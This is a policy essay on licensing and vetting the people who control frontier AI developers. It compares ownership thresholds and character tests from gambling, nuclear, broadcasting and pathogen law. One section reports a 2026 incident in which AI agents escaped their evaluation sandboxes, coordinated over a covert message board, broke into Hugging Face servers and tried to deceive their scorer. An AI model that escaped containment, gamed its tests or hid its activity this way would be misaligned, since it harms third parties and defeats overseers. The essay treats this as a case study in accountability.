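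OpenAI's history shows that even a board can struggle to tell whether it is getting accurate information. The company's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired*. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account is disputed, and the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. By Toner's account, the directors took years to conclude that they could not rely on Altman's answers, even though they could question him directly and saw him far more often than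 a regulator would.

Employees are the authority's main alternative source of information, but they work for the people they might have to report. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. The public record doesn't show which account is right, so that record would be a poor basis for finding anyone unsuitable.

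### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The AI agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped through an internal software store called Artifactory, which they also used as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

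The agents seem to have been trying to get a better test result. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

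The agents' actions, and the training and testing decisions that contributed to them, could all have occurred under an entirely honest chief executive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed the actions. It traces them partly to training, which had rewarded some agents for cheating by exploiting flaws in their test environment. The evaluation then gave the agents tasks that might have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for the evaluation, and its technical report (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

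Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to explanations that begin with the agents' behavior. They see a series of management failures lasting 64 days:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but did not shut them down |
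| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, applied partial fixes and resumed the evaluations |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 20–29 | OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement, shut down the research models on July 23 and found a last copy still running on July 29 |

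Their objection is persuasive about responsibility, since people at OpenAI set the tasks, loosened the safeguards and decided to carry on. It gives less support to vetting. On-call staff made the decision on June 27, and a test of owners and executives would not normally cover them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. The company learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. Better channels for warnings might have changed what these people did, but vetting the chief executive would not have given them the missing information.

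Senior managers may have made some of the other choices. Branch (2026) writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that decisions such as switching off safeguards "presumably landed on Altman's desk", but the public record does not establish who made them. Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's activities "reckless". A suitability test could disqualify someone for recklessness, but the authority would have needed evidence of it before July.

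Similar incidents at other companies also suggest that one leader's character was not the cause. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The three companies have different leaders, but all were testing powerful agents with inadequate containment. A license condition could address the containment problem directly by requiring a developer to stop an evaluation when an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to get independent approval before resuming. Some lawmakers proposed a related remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require a means of shutdown and let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

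Honest leadership mattered more after the attack, when OpenAI decided what to tell outsiders. It admitted to missed warnings in a published 37-page report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts. But it asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the earlier alerts and the slow shutdown. Senator Hawley accused OpenAI of withholding important details and giving the reviewers too little to work with (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A less scrupulous company could have released much less, and outsiders would have struggled to know what was missing.

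The attack therefore somewhat supports the argument about honest reporting but barely supports the one about malevolence. It also makes one premise of the coup argument more believable, because hundreds of agents divided up the work and tried to hide it. However, their developers did not direct them to do this, whereas a founder who wanted such a force would have to direct it.

### Well-meaning leaders under pressure

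Competition can lead a decent executive to take the same risks as a reckless one. New York University professor Justin Cappos says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

Vetting chief executives would not remove the competitive incentive to skip a containment review. Suppose a thorough review would cost Company A $50 million and delay its next model by two months. If a rival skips the review, Company A also loses $300 million in sales to that rival. A scrupulous chief executive might accept the $350 million total, but investors might then replace her with someone who wouldn't. If licenses required both companies to do the review, each would spend $50 million and neither could gain customers by skipping it.

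Leaders have some freedom to resist this pressure. OpenAI paused some of its model work after the attack and delayed its Astra model, which probably hurt its business. But it did so after a public scandal, when continuing would also have hurt the company. Vetting might make voluntary caution more common, and it would matter most where a rule left room for judgment, such as whether a strange test result was serious enough to report.

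### Governments and developers outside the license

The dictators in Althaus and Baumann's argument controlled states, and a developer license would not cover a head of government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Vetting Company A's founder would not stop a president from ordering such systems from the company. The license could forbid Company A to supply them, but the president's government might control the authority that enforces the license.

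A national license would also not cover foreign developers that do no business in the country. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to soon reach capabilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face attack. Someone the authority had barred from owning Company A could use one of those models for a cyberattack.

These gaps matter less for a coup plot that depends on exclusive access to a better model than everyone else has. Someone barred from buying a developer could still download last year's model, but the police, the army and every other company would have it too. Vetting the leaders of the few most advanced developers could therefore reduce the risk of a coup even if it did little against ordinary misuse. The benefit would shrink if an unlicensed foreign developer took the lead.

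### Conditions on how control is shared

A license could also limit what any one person can do, whatever that person's character. These conditions would address different failures from a suitability test:

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability test | A person with a known record of deceit or abuse taking control | A person with a clean record, or one whom power later corrupts |
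| Removable chief executive | A leader who proves dishonest or reckless in office | A leader whose allies choose the directors |
| Expiry date for supervoting shares | A founder keeping majority control indefinitely | Misconduct before the date |
| Independent directors | Executives approving their own risky plans | Plans the executives conceal from the board |
| Several people's consent for sensitive access | One person secretly copying, altering or misusing a model | A group acting together |

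If the extra votes on the Company A founder's supervoting shares expire after, say, seven years, the founder's share of the votes will fall from 52.6% to 10%. Other shareholders could then elect new directors and replace a chief executive corrupted by power, which a test at the time of licensing could not do. But the expiry also raises the overseas investor's share of the votes from 10.5% to 20%. That investor, whom nobody has vetted, becomes the largest voter without buying any shares.

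A board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to keep that person out. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back in less than a week. Employees had rallied to him on social media, in what The Hindu's *How the cracks in OpenAI’s foundation reignited mistrust in Sam Altman* describes as an apparent uprising against the board. A license could require the licensing authority's consent before a dismissed executive returned, but the authority would then have to judge whether the directors had good grounds for the dismissal, which would itself be a kind of suitability test.

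Independent directors need information as well as votes. Toner said that two OpenAI executives brought screenshots and other evidence of their concerns to the board only a month before the dismissal. A license could give directors the right to question safety staff and read incident reports without going through the chief executive. This would help against a leader who had never lied before and would have passed a suitability test.

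Joint consent is the most direct defense against a secret loyalty or the private use of an unreleased model. Suppose that two in every hundred people in senior posts would abuse such access. If one person controls it, the risk is 2%. If three people must agree and each is chosen independently, the chance that all three would abuse it is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008,

or eight in a million. A suitability test that caught half of the abusers would reduce the risk with one person in control only to about 1%. On these invented figures, sharing access is far more effective than vetting.

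The calculation fails if the founder chooses the other two people. A founder who intended to abuse the model would pick accomplices, and the risk would return to about 2%. Vetting the founder would again halve the risk. Joint consent therefore works best when someone independent of the founder appoints the other key holders.

Consent rules can also slow an emergency response. OpenAI took three days to shut down its research models after it linked them to the Hugging Face attack, and a rule that three executives must agree to a shutdown could have lengthened the delay. A sensible license would require several people's consent to copy a model, change its training or reduce its safeguards, but let any one of them shut it down.

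## Who controls today's frontier developers, and who would be tested?

A licensing authority can vet only the people its statute covers, and a developer's largest shareholders are often not the people who control it. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than the seven founders combined but has no vote there. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but, according to Parameter, owns none of it.

### How a law can define control

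The simplest rule would test anyone who owns more than a set percentage of the shares. If that were 10%, Company A's overseas investor, who has 20%, would be tested, but the founder, who has exactly 10%, would not. If the law counted votes instead, both would be tested, because the founder has 52.6% of the votes and the investor has 10.5%. A threshold of 25% of the votes would cover only the founder.

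Percentage thresholds for shares or votes miss a body like the foundation that might appoint Company A's directors without owning shares, so a law can also cover anyone with the power to appoint or remove directors. Contracts can confer power that a count of shares or votes would not reveal. Until October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive cloud rights at OpenAI, and OpenAI faced long-standing restrictions on raising capital. A new agreement ended both (Fortune, 2025). Someone who can only veto a decision is usually less dangerous than someone who can order a training run, but a veto over a safety measure could do serious harm.

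The law can also list posts, such as chief executive or finance director. This covers executives who own no part of the company, if the company uses the listed titles or the law defines the posts by the work involved.

### Nevada's rules for listed gambling companies

Nevada combines all these methods. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 16, Publicly Traded Corporations and Public Offerings of Securities* (2026) defines control as the power, direct or indirect, to direct a company's management and policies, whether it comes from shares, a contract, a proxy or anything else. Around that general definition, the state has set fixed thresholds for shareholders:

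| Holding in a listed gambling company | What the holder must do |
|---|---|
| Any amount, voting or nonvoting | Apply for a finding of suitability if the Commission has reason to require it |
| More than 5% of a class of voting shares | Notify the Commission |
| More than 10% of a class of voting shares | Apply for a finding of suitability within 30 days, or sell down to 10% |
| More than 10% and up to 25%, as a passive institution | Apply for a waiver instead |

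The 5% duty appears in Justia's *2021 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2021). In FindLaw's text, the 10% rule applies to anyone who passes the threshold "individually or in association with others", so four allies with 3% each can't avoid it by buying separately. The rule also counts each class of voting shares on its own, so Company A's founder, who holds 100% of the supervoting class, would have to apply whatever share of the whole company that class represented.

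The waiver is for banks, insurers, pension funds and investment funds that hold shares only as an investment. The institution must swear that this is its only purpose, name the people who direct its votes and disclose any sanctions from the past ten years. It may vote and may question management as a stock analyst would, but it may not try to change the company's policies or elect a majority of the board. If its intentions change, it must tell the regulator within two business days.

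A fund can drift over the 25% ceiling without buying anything. Suppose it holds 250 million of a casino company's 1,000 million voting shares, and the company buys back and cancels 100 million shares from other holders. The fund now has

250 / 900 = 27.8%,

which Nevada permits, because it tolerates up to 29% where a buyback caused the increase. A buyback of 150 million shares would take the fund to 29.4%, and it would lose the waiver.

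The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Adopted Amendments to Regulation 16* (2010) raised Nevada's ceiling from 15%. A law firm's guide from about 2009, TAG Alliances' *A Practical Guide to Nevada Gaming Law for Institutional Investors*, noted that the state had never refused an institution a waiver. The guide doesn't establish whether this was because the applicants were harmless or because the check was light. The rules for unlisted gambling companies are tougher. Under amendments by the Nevada Gaming Commission (2011), anyone with more than 5% needs a license and even the smallest shareholder must register.

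Under Regulation 16, the president, the principal executive, operating and financial officers, and the heads of technology and information also normally need a finding of suitability. So do the chair of the board, the chair of the audit committee, the lead director and any director who holds more than 5% of a class of voting securities. Unless control of the company is changing, these people can start work before the Commission has vetted them. That works for a casino, where a bad appointee can do only limited damage in a few months, but a frontier developer's new chief executive could copy or misuse a model in the first week.

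### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, describes the right to dismiss directors as non-exclusive, meaning someone else can also remove them. It adds that the Foundation can halt a model's release.

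When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft received 27% of the equity, then worth about $135 billion, and the Foundation held about 26%. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If Microsoft bought no shares in that round, its stake fell to about

27% × (1 − 122/852) = 23.1%.

A test triggered at 25% of equity would then have stopped applying to Microsoft even if Microsoft had sold no shares. The Foundation's position is also unclear. A shareholder table that circulated in April 2026 put its stake at 25.8%, but Parameter notes that the table seems to come from public filings and private share sales, not from OpenAI's own register. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly reached about 13% in the same round.

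The Foundation also has rights to more shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and these rights at another $26.8 billion. A law with a 25% threshold would have to specify whether unexercised rights count toward it. Nevada's definition of acquiring control includes them.

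Nobody owns a nonprofit, so an authority that traced control of OpenAI upwards would arrive at the Foundation's board. *Our structure* lists eight directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The Foundation later added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at CAISI.

### Anthropic after its flotation

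Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes two special shares that give their holders control of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders, holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders therefore can't elect any director against the wishes of the trust and the founders.

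Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of them decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. This arrangement would test the drafting of any percentage rule. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a law divided Founder LLC's votes equally among its members, each founder would have

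50.1% / 7 + 1.6% = 8.8%.

None of the seven would reach 10% alone, though together they win every general vote. A rule like Nevada's, which adds up the holdings of people acting together, would cover them all.

Amazon has 14.7% of Anthropic's equity and Google has 13.7%, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported from an amended filing. All of these shares are nonvoting. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its loan notes into shares, but it has kept a contractual cap that prevents this. The nonvoting shares become ordinary voting shares when Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Based on the share counts in the filing, a buyer of Amazon's whole stake would have about a fifth of the ordinary shares and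 a tenth of all votes.

Whether the founders as a group own more than 10% depends on whether options and convertible notes are counted. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their stake at "about 10%", worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. That is about 10% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at that price with all options and convertible notes included, but nearly 14% of the $1.1 trillion value of the shares already issued. The 14% figure is a little too high because the founders' holdings include some options. A statute that said only "10% of the shares" would invite a dispute over which shares to count.

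Anthropic's IPO filing does not name outside investors with less than 5% unless they sold shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, although Singapore's state fund GIC has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, New York's disclosure law will apply its 50% threshold, and Amazon and Google both hold far less than that.

### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek

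Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright. In early 2025 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each owned about 3% of Alphabet, but their supervoting shares gave Page about 27% of the votes and Brin about 25%. Brin is so close to a 25% threshold that a modest gift of shares could decide whether he faced a test. Mark Zuckerberg was far above that threshold at Meta, where he had about 61% of the votes that year with roughly 13% of the equity.

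Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. Before the merger, Musk reportedly held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. The IPO can't have changed these shares much, since SpaceX sold only about 5% of the company, raising up to $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. The merger's effect on them is less certain, but a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, describes the IPO as having concentrated power with Musk.

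DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has the simplest control structure, but its ownership figures are the oldest. In May 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of it through two holding companies. Any outside investment since then would have reduced his share, but only a very large amount would have brought it below half.

### Who would cross each threshold

For OpenAI, the table counts the power to appoint directors as votes. For Anthropic, it counts votes on general shareholder matters.

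| Developer and date of figures | Over 10% of equity | Over 25% of equity | Over 50% of equity | Over 10% of votes | Over 25% of votes | Over 50% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 to April 2026 | Microsoft, the Foundation, SoftBank | Microsoft and the Foundation in October 2025; unclear since | Nobody | The Foundation | The Foundation | The Foundation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amazon, Google | Nobody | Nobody | Founder LLC | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |
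| Alphabet, early 2025 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Page, Brin | Page; Brin on the line | Nobody alone |
| Meta, early 2025 | Zuckerberg | Nobody | Nobody | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI), before the 2026 merger | Musk | Musk | Nobody | Musk | Musk | Musk |
| DeepSeek, May 2024 | Liang | Liang | Liang | Liang | Liang | Liang |

Equity is a poor guide to control at any threshold. A 50% threshold would cover only Liang, who might not need an American license. At 10%, the authority would examine Amazon and SoftBank but neither of Alphabet's founders.

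A test based on voting power works much better, and for most of these companies a 10% threshold gives the same result as a 50% threshold. Alphabet is an exception because Page and Brin hold a majority of the votes only together. The lower threshold would add both of them, which has little downside because both clearly matter.

Several of the names in the table are organizations, which have no character to assess, so the authority would have to decide which people to test for each one. If a 10% equity rule made Google a tested owner of Anthropic, the authority would look first to Alphabet's board and then to Page and Brin, whose combined votes control Alphabet, a competitor of Anthropic.

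### People and suppliers the percentages miss

The table omits Anthropic's trust, although its trustees choose most of the board. Financial Express reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, currently chairs it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the trust's power. Nevada's class-by-class rule would also cover the trust, because the trust's one share is 100% of a class that elects directors.

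At OpenAI, percentage thresholds would cover the Foundation but no individual on its board. A law that tested only the company's directors would miss two people with a direct say over safety. Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano is a member of that committee but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Executives such as Altman can have great power with little or no stock. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has less than 1% of its ordinary shares, mostly as options. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would face no test under a rule that listed only the top posts at Alphabet, so the list has to include posts at the subsidiary that trains the models.

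Suppliers of computing power are the hardest to classify. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. One supplier is SpaceX, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter, cites SpaceX's prospectus as showing that the contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. Either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. Musk, who has no disclosed stake in Anthropic and leads a rival developer, could therefore withdraw computing capacity worth $15 billion a year on three months' notice.

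That gives SpaceX leverage, but not control in Nevada's sense. SpaceX would lose income by canceling, and Anthropic has other suppliers. Testing Musk's honesty would do little to address the risk, because an honest supplier might still cancel for commercial reasons. A license condition could address it more directly by requiring longer notice, or enough spare capacity to keep security and monitoring systems running.

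### How many people should the authority test?

A test required only of individuals with more than half the votes would apply to Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang, but to nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The rule would be cheap to run, but it would give founders a reason to copy Anthropic and put their votes into a jointly held company.

A wide definition would produce a long list. For Anthropic, it could cover the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside its flotation (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC), plus Amazon and two more computing suppliers, SpaceX and CoreWeave. If each of these ten companies has 20 directors and senior executives, the authority would have to vet 200 people outside Anthropic. Most would have no influence over how Anthropic trains or uses a model. The authority might spend months on the head of Micron's audit committee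 while a new trustee, with a real say in choosing Anthropic's board, waited to be vetted.

A better list would include anyone who can appoint or remove directors, win a general vote, or order a model's training and release. At Anthropic, these are the seven founders, the trustees, the other directors and a few senior executives, roughly 20 people in all. The number at OpenAI would be similar, counting the Foundation's board. Nevada's 10% rule would cover most of these owners if it were applied to each voting class and to people acting together, and a list of posts would cover the executives.

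Amazon, Google and Microsoft would still need separate treatment. Nevada's waiver is for financial institutions that seek only a return on their money, but these companies also sell computing to the developers they invest in and build competing models. A developer license could instead require each company to declare its contractual rights and report any change. The authority could keep a power like Nevada's to summon any individual who turned out to be influencing the developer's decisions. The statute should limit that power by requiring written evidence of the influence. Nevada's standard, which requires only a "reason to believe" that someone's ownership conflicts with state policy, would let officials summon almost any shareholder.

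## What would the test ask, and could it identify unsuitable people?

A licensing authority could assess the people who control a developer in two ways. Under an open standard, officials would decide whether each person has good character, using any evidence they think relevant. Under a closed list, they would check each person for listed facts, such as specified convictions, and approve anyone with none. Officials applying an open standard could exclude a dishonest founder whom no court has convicted. But they would have to predict people's conduct from their past, and a study of lawyers suggests that such predictions are poor.

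### Character clauses in nuclear and broadcasting law

People who want to license frontier AI often cite nuclear power as a model. Under section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act (*License applications* in the U.S. Code), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can demand the information it needs to judge "the character of the applicant", along with its finances, technical ability and citizenship. Applicants for a reactor license must answer under oath. Section 308(b) of the Communications Act (*Requirements for license* in the U.S. Code) has almost the same list. Applicants for a station license must give the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) whatever facts it prescribes about their "citizenship, character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications".

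Neither section defines character. If a congressional drafter copied one of them into an AI bill and changed only the agency's name, the bill would contain a suitability test that its sponsors might never have discussed. The applicant would usually be a company, so the agency would also have to decide whose conduct counted as the company's character.

The clause could also matter after the license was granted. The U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses* section lets the NRC revoke a license over a material false statement in the application, or over facts that would have justified refusing the license. If Company A's founder had concealed an earlier fraud, an AI agency with the same power could reopen its decision years later.

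### Nevada's open standard

Nevada's gambling law is more explicit. Under the *Qualifications for license, finding of suitability or approval* section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Nevada Gaming Commission may approve only "a person of good character, honesty and integrity". It also considers the applicant's past activities, criminal record, reputation, habits and associations, and whether the money comes from a suitable source. The applicant must prove all this, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. People who pass must continue to meet the standard.

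The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 3* (2026) also requires that an applicant's background, reputation and associations not bring adverse publicity to the state or its gambling industry. Under another of the commission's rules, a license is a revocable privilege, and applicants must accept the risk of public embarrassment.

These rules suit an industry that organized crime once infiltrated through respectable-looking partners. They would also work well against AI investors who won't disclose the source of their money. If Company A's overseas shareholder refused to explain how it funded a 20% stake, the authority wouldn't have to prove that the money was criminal. The publicity rule suits AI much less well, because almost every well-known AI executive has attracted hostile coverage, some of it for good reasons and some for taking an unpopular position.

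An AI statute could divide the burden of proof. Applicants would have to prove the facts they know best, such as their sources of money and any past sanctions. The authority would have to prove any accusation of dishonesty, because otherwise a founder might have to disprove every allegation made by a former colleague.

### A closed list for dangerous pathogens

For the US select agent program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* section requires the attorney general to screen a laboratory, the official responsible for it and any individual who owns or controls it. At a commercial laboratory, that last group includes anyone who owns at least half of the company or its voting stock, or who manages the regulated pathogens or the people with access to them. Government laboratories and public universities are exempt from the screening of owners.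 At private universities and charities, the rule covers managers but has no ownership threshold.

The screening looks for nine types of "restricted person", which the U.S. Code defines as someone who:

- is under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- has a conviction for such a crime
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses controlled drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
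- has a past commitment to a mental institution, or a formal finding of mental incapacity
- is a national of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, without being a permanent US resident, or acts for such a state
- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to a terrorist organization or acts for one

Officials can check most of these facts in government records, and applicants can usually tell beforehand whether they will pass. But many of the facts have little to do with honesty. The table applies the pathogen list and Nevada's standard to five imaginary people who want to control Company A.

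| Applicant | Pathogen list | Nevada's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who twice deceived regulators and paid civil penalties | Passes | Probably fails |
| Executive with a drug felony at 19 and a clean record since | Fails | Could pass |
| Director awaiting trial for a serious crime | Fails while the indictment stands | Commission decides |
| Investor who will not explain the source of the money | Passes | Fails |
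| Buyer with a clean record and a secret plan to misuse a model | Passes | Passes unless someone reveals the plan |

A closed list for AI would need different entries. Convictions for fraud, official findings that a person lied to a regulator, and current bans on serving as a company director would be relevant. If the list included these, the founder in the first row would fail. The list could omit psychiatric history and old drug offenses.

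Even the pathogen rules leave room for judgment. According to FindLaw, officials may also refuse registration if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects an owner of terrorism or of being a foreign power's agent, or if refusal is necessary to protect public health and safety. People with access to the pathogens must also join a suitability assessment program that their laboratory runs, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* section, a laboratory has 30 days to appeal the loss of its registration, and an individual has 180 days to appeal the loss of access.

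### Three Mile Island Unit 1

The NRC applied its character clause in lengthy proceedings after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which destroyed the reactor in Unit 2. Unit 1 was already shut for refueling, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut during hearings on issues including the competence and integrity of the operator, Metropolitan Edison.

In 1981, investigators found that two senior operators had cheated on an NRC examination, and the hearings reopened. Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 operator, said that before the accident, staff there had falsified tests for reactor coolant leaks. Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty in 1984 to one criminal charge over the leak tests and no contest to six others.

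In May 1985, the NRC's commissioners voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. They asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the operator had the character to run the plant safely and obey the rules. They considered its candor, its truthfulness, and its willingness to follow regulations and take responsibility for safety, looking at the whole pattern of conduct, including attempts to put things right. By then a new company, GPU Nuclear, ran the plant and many of the managers had changed. The NRC also barred Unit 2's former operators from responsible positions at Unit 1 without its consent.

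The NRC's approach had two strengths. It tied character to safety instead of private morals, and it could deal with compromised individuals without closing the plant permanently. Unit 1 ran until 2019 without a serious accident, although nobody can say how much the integrity review contributed. An examination, a whistleblower and prosecutors exposed the dishonesty, and a general assessment of the managers' character before the accident might have missed all of it.

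The review also took six years. A reactor can stay shut for that long, at great expense to its owner. If an AI authority let Company A keep working during a review of that length, the founder could train several generations of models before the authority decided. If it stopped the work, Company A might lose its business even if the authority eventually cleared the founder.

### RKO and the FCC's retreat

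RKO General owned television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. In 1980, the FCC voted four to three against renewing their licenses. Much of the misconduct it cited was by RKO's parent, General Tire and Rubber, which had made illegal political contributions, bribed foreign officials and pressed its suppliers to advertise on RKO's stations. The FCC also objected to inaccurate financial reports and to RKO's lack of candor during the license proceedings.

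A federal appeals court accepted only the last ground in 1981, and only for the Boston station. It sent the other two cases back to the FCC. RKO lost the Boston station in 1982, but litigation over its other stations continued for years. In 1987, an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold any of them, after its radio network had overcharged advertisers and RKO had misled the agency. RKO sold its stations instead of litigating to a final decision.

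Meanwhile, the FCC had narrowed its test. In a January 1986 policy statement, it continued to treat violations of broadcasting law and false statements to the FCC as relevant misconduct. Outside broadcasting, it would normally consider only fraud against the government, crimes of dishonesty and media-related antitrust violations. In general, a court or agency had to have made a finding of misconduct, and the conduct had to be less than ten years old. The FCC left an exception for conduct that would shock the conscience, and in 1990 it widened the policy to cover all felonies.

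The wording of section 308(b) had not changed, but the FCC was now applying something close to a closed list. The NRC and the FCC therefore both came to place great weight on whether a company tells its regulator the truth. Truthfulness is also the strongest candidate for an AI test, because incident reporting depends on it and officials can often check statements against documents.

### Do past records predict misconduct?

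No one has tested whether an executive's record predicts misconduct at a frontier developer, because there are too few such executives. Lawyers are a much larger group to study, and every American state investigates applicants' character, including their criminal, employment and financial history, before admitting them to practice.

*The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) compared what 1,343 applicants to the Connecticut bar had disclosed with whether they were later disciplined. The lawyers had joined the bar between 1989 and 1992, according to an earlier report on the research, LSAC's *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*. Some disclosures were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but their predictive power was "extremely low". Several were more closely associated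 with mild discipline than with severe discipline, the opposite of what a test meant to prevent serious harm needs.

The links that did exist may have had little to do with character. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman suggest that a lawyer's career path may explain part of them. For example, a graduate with heavy debts may end up working alone for individual clients, while a richer classmate joins a large firm. The first lawyer has less support and more clients who are likely to complain, even if both are equally honest. Law360's *Do Atty Hopefuls With Criminal Records Get A Fair Shake?* covers a report that describes a Connecticut study in which student debt appeared to make discipline more likely but a criminal record did not.

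Levin (2014), in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, found only one other published study of whether conduct before admission to the bar is related to later discipline. That study, from Minnesota, suggested some relationship but was not rigorously designed. Levin also points out that bar examiners reject hardly anyone. Connecticut refused one or two applicants a year, about 0.14%, and several other states refused between 0.18% and 1%.

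The Connecticut study may understate how much misconduct the test prevented. Rejected applicants never practiced in the state, so nobody can observe whether they would have misbehaved. People with bad records may also have avoided law school because they expected to fail the test. Levin acknowledges both possibilities. But the examiners rejected so few people that the rejections can't have prevented much misconduct unless those few were exceptionally dangerous.

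These results may not fully apply to AI executives. Many bar applicants are in their twenties and have never held a position of trust, whereas a 50-year-old chief executive may have run several companies and dealt with regulators for decades. That longer record could make prediction easier, but leading a frontier developer brings temptations that no earlier job offered. Levin cites research finding that workplaces strongly affect how lawyers behave, and Company A's executives could likewise behave differently under pressure after a rival releases a better model.

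### What FTX's licenses missed

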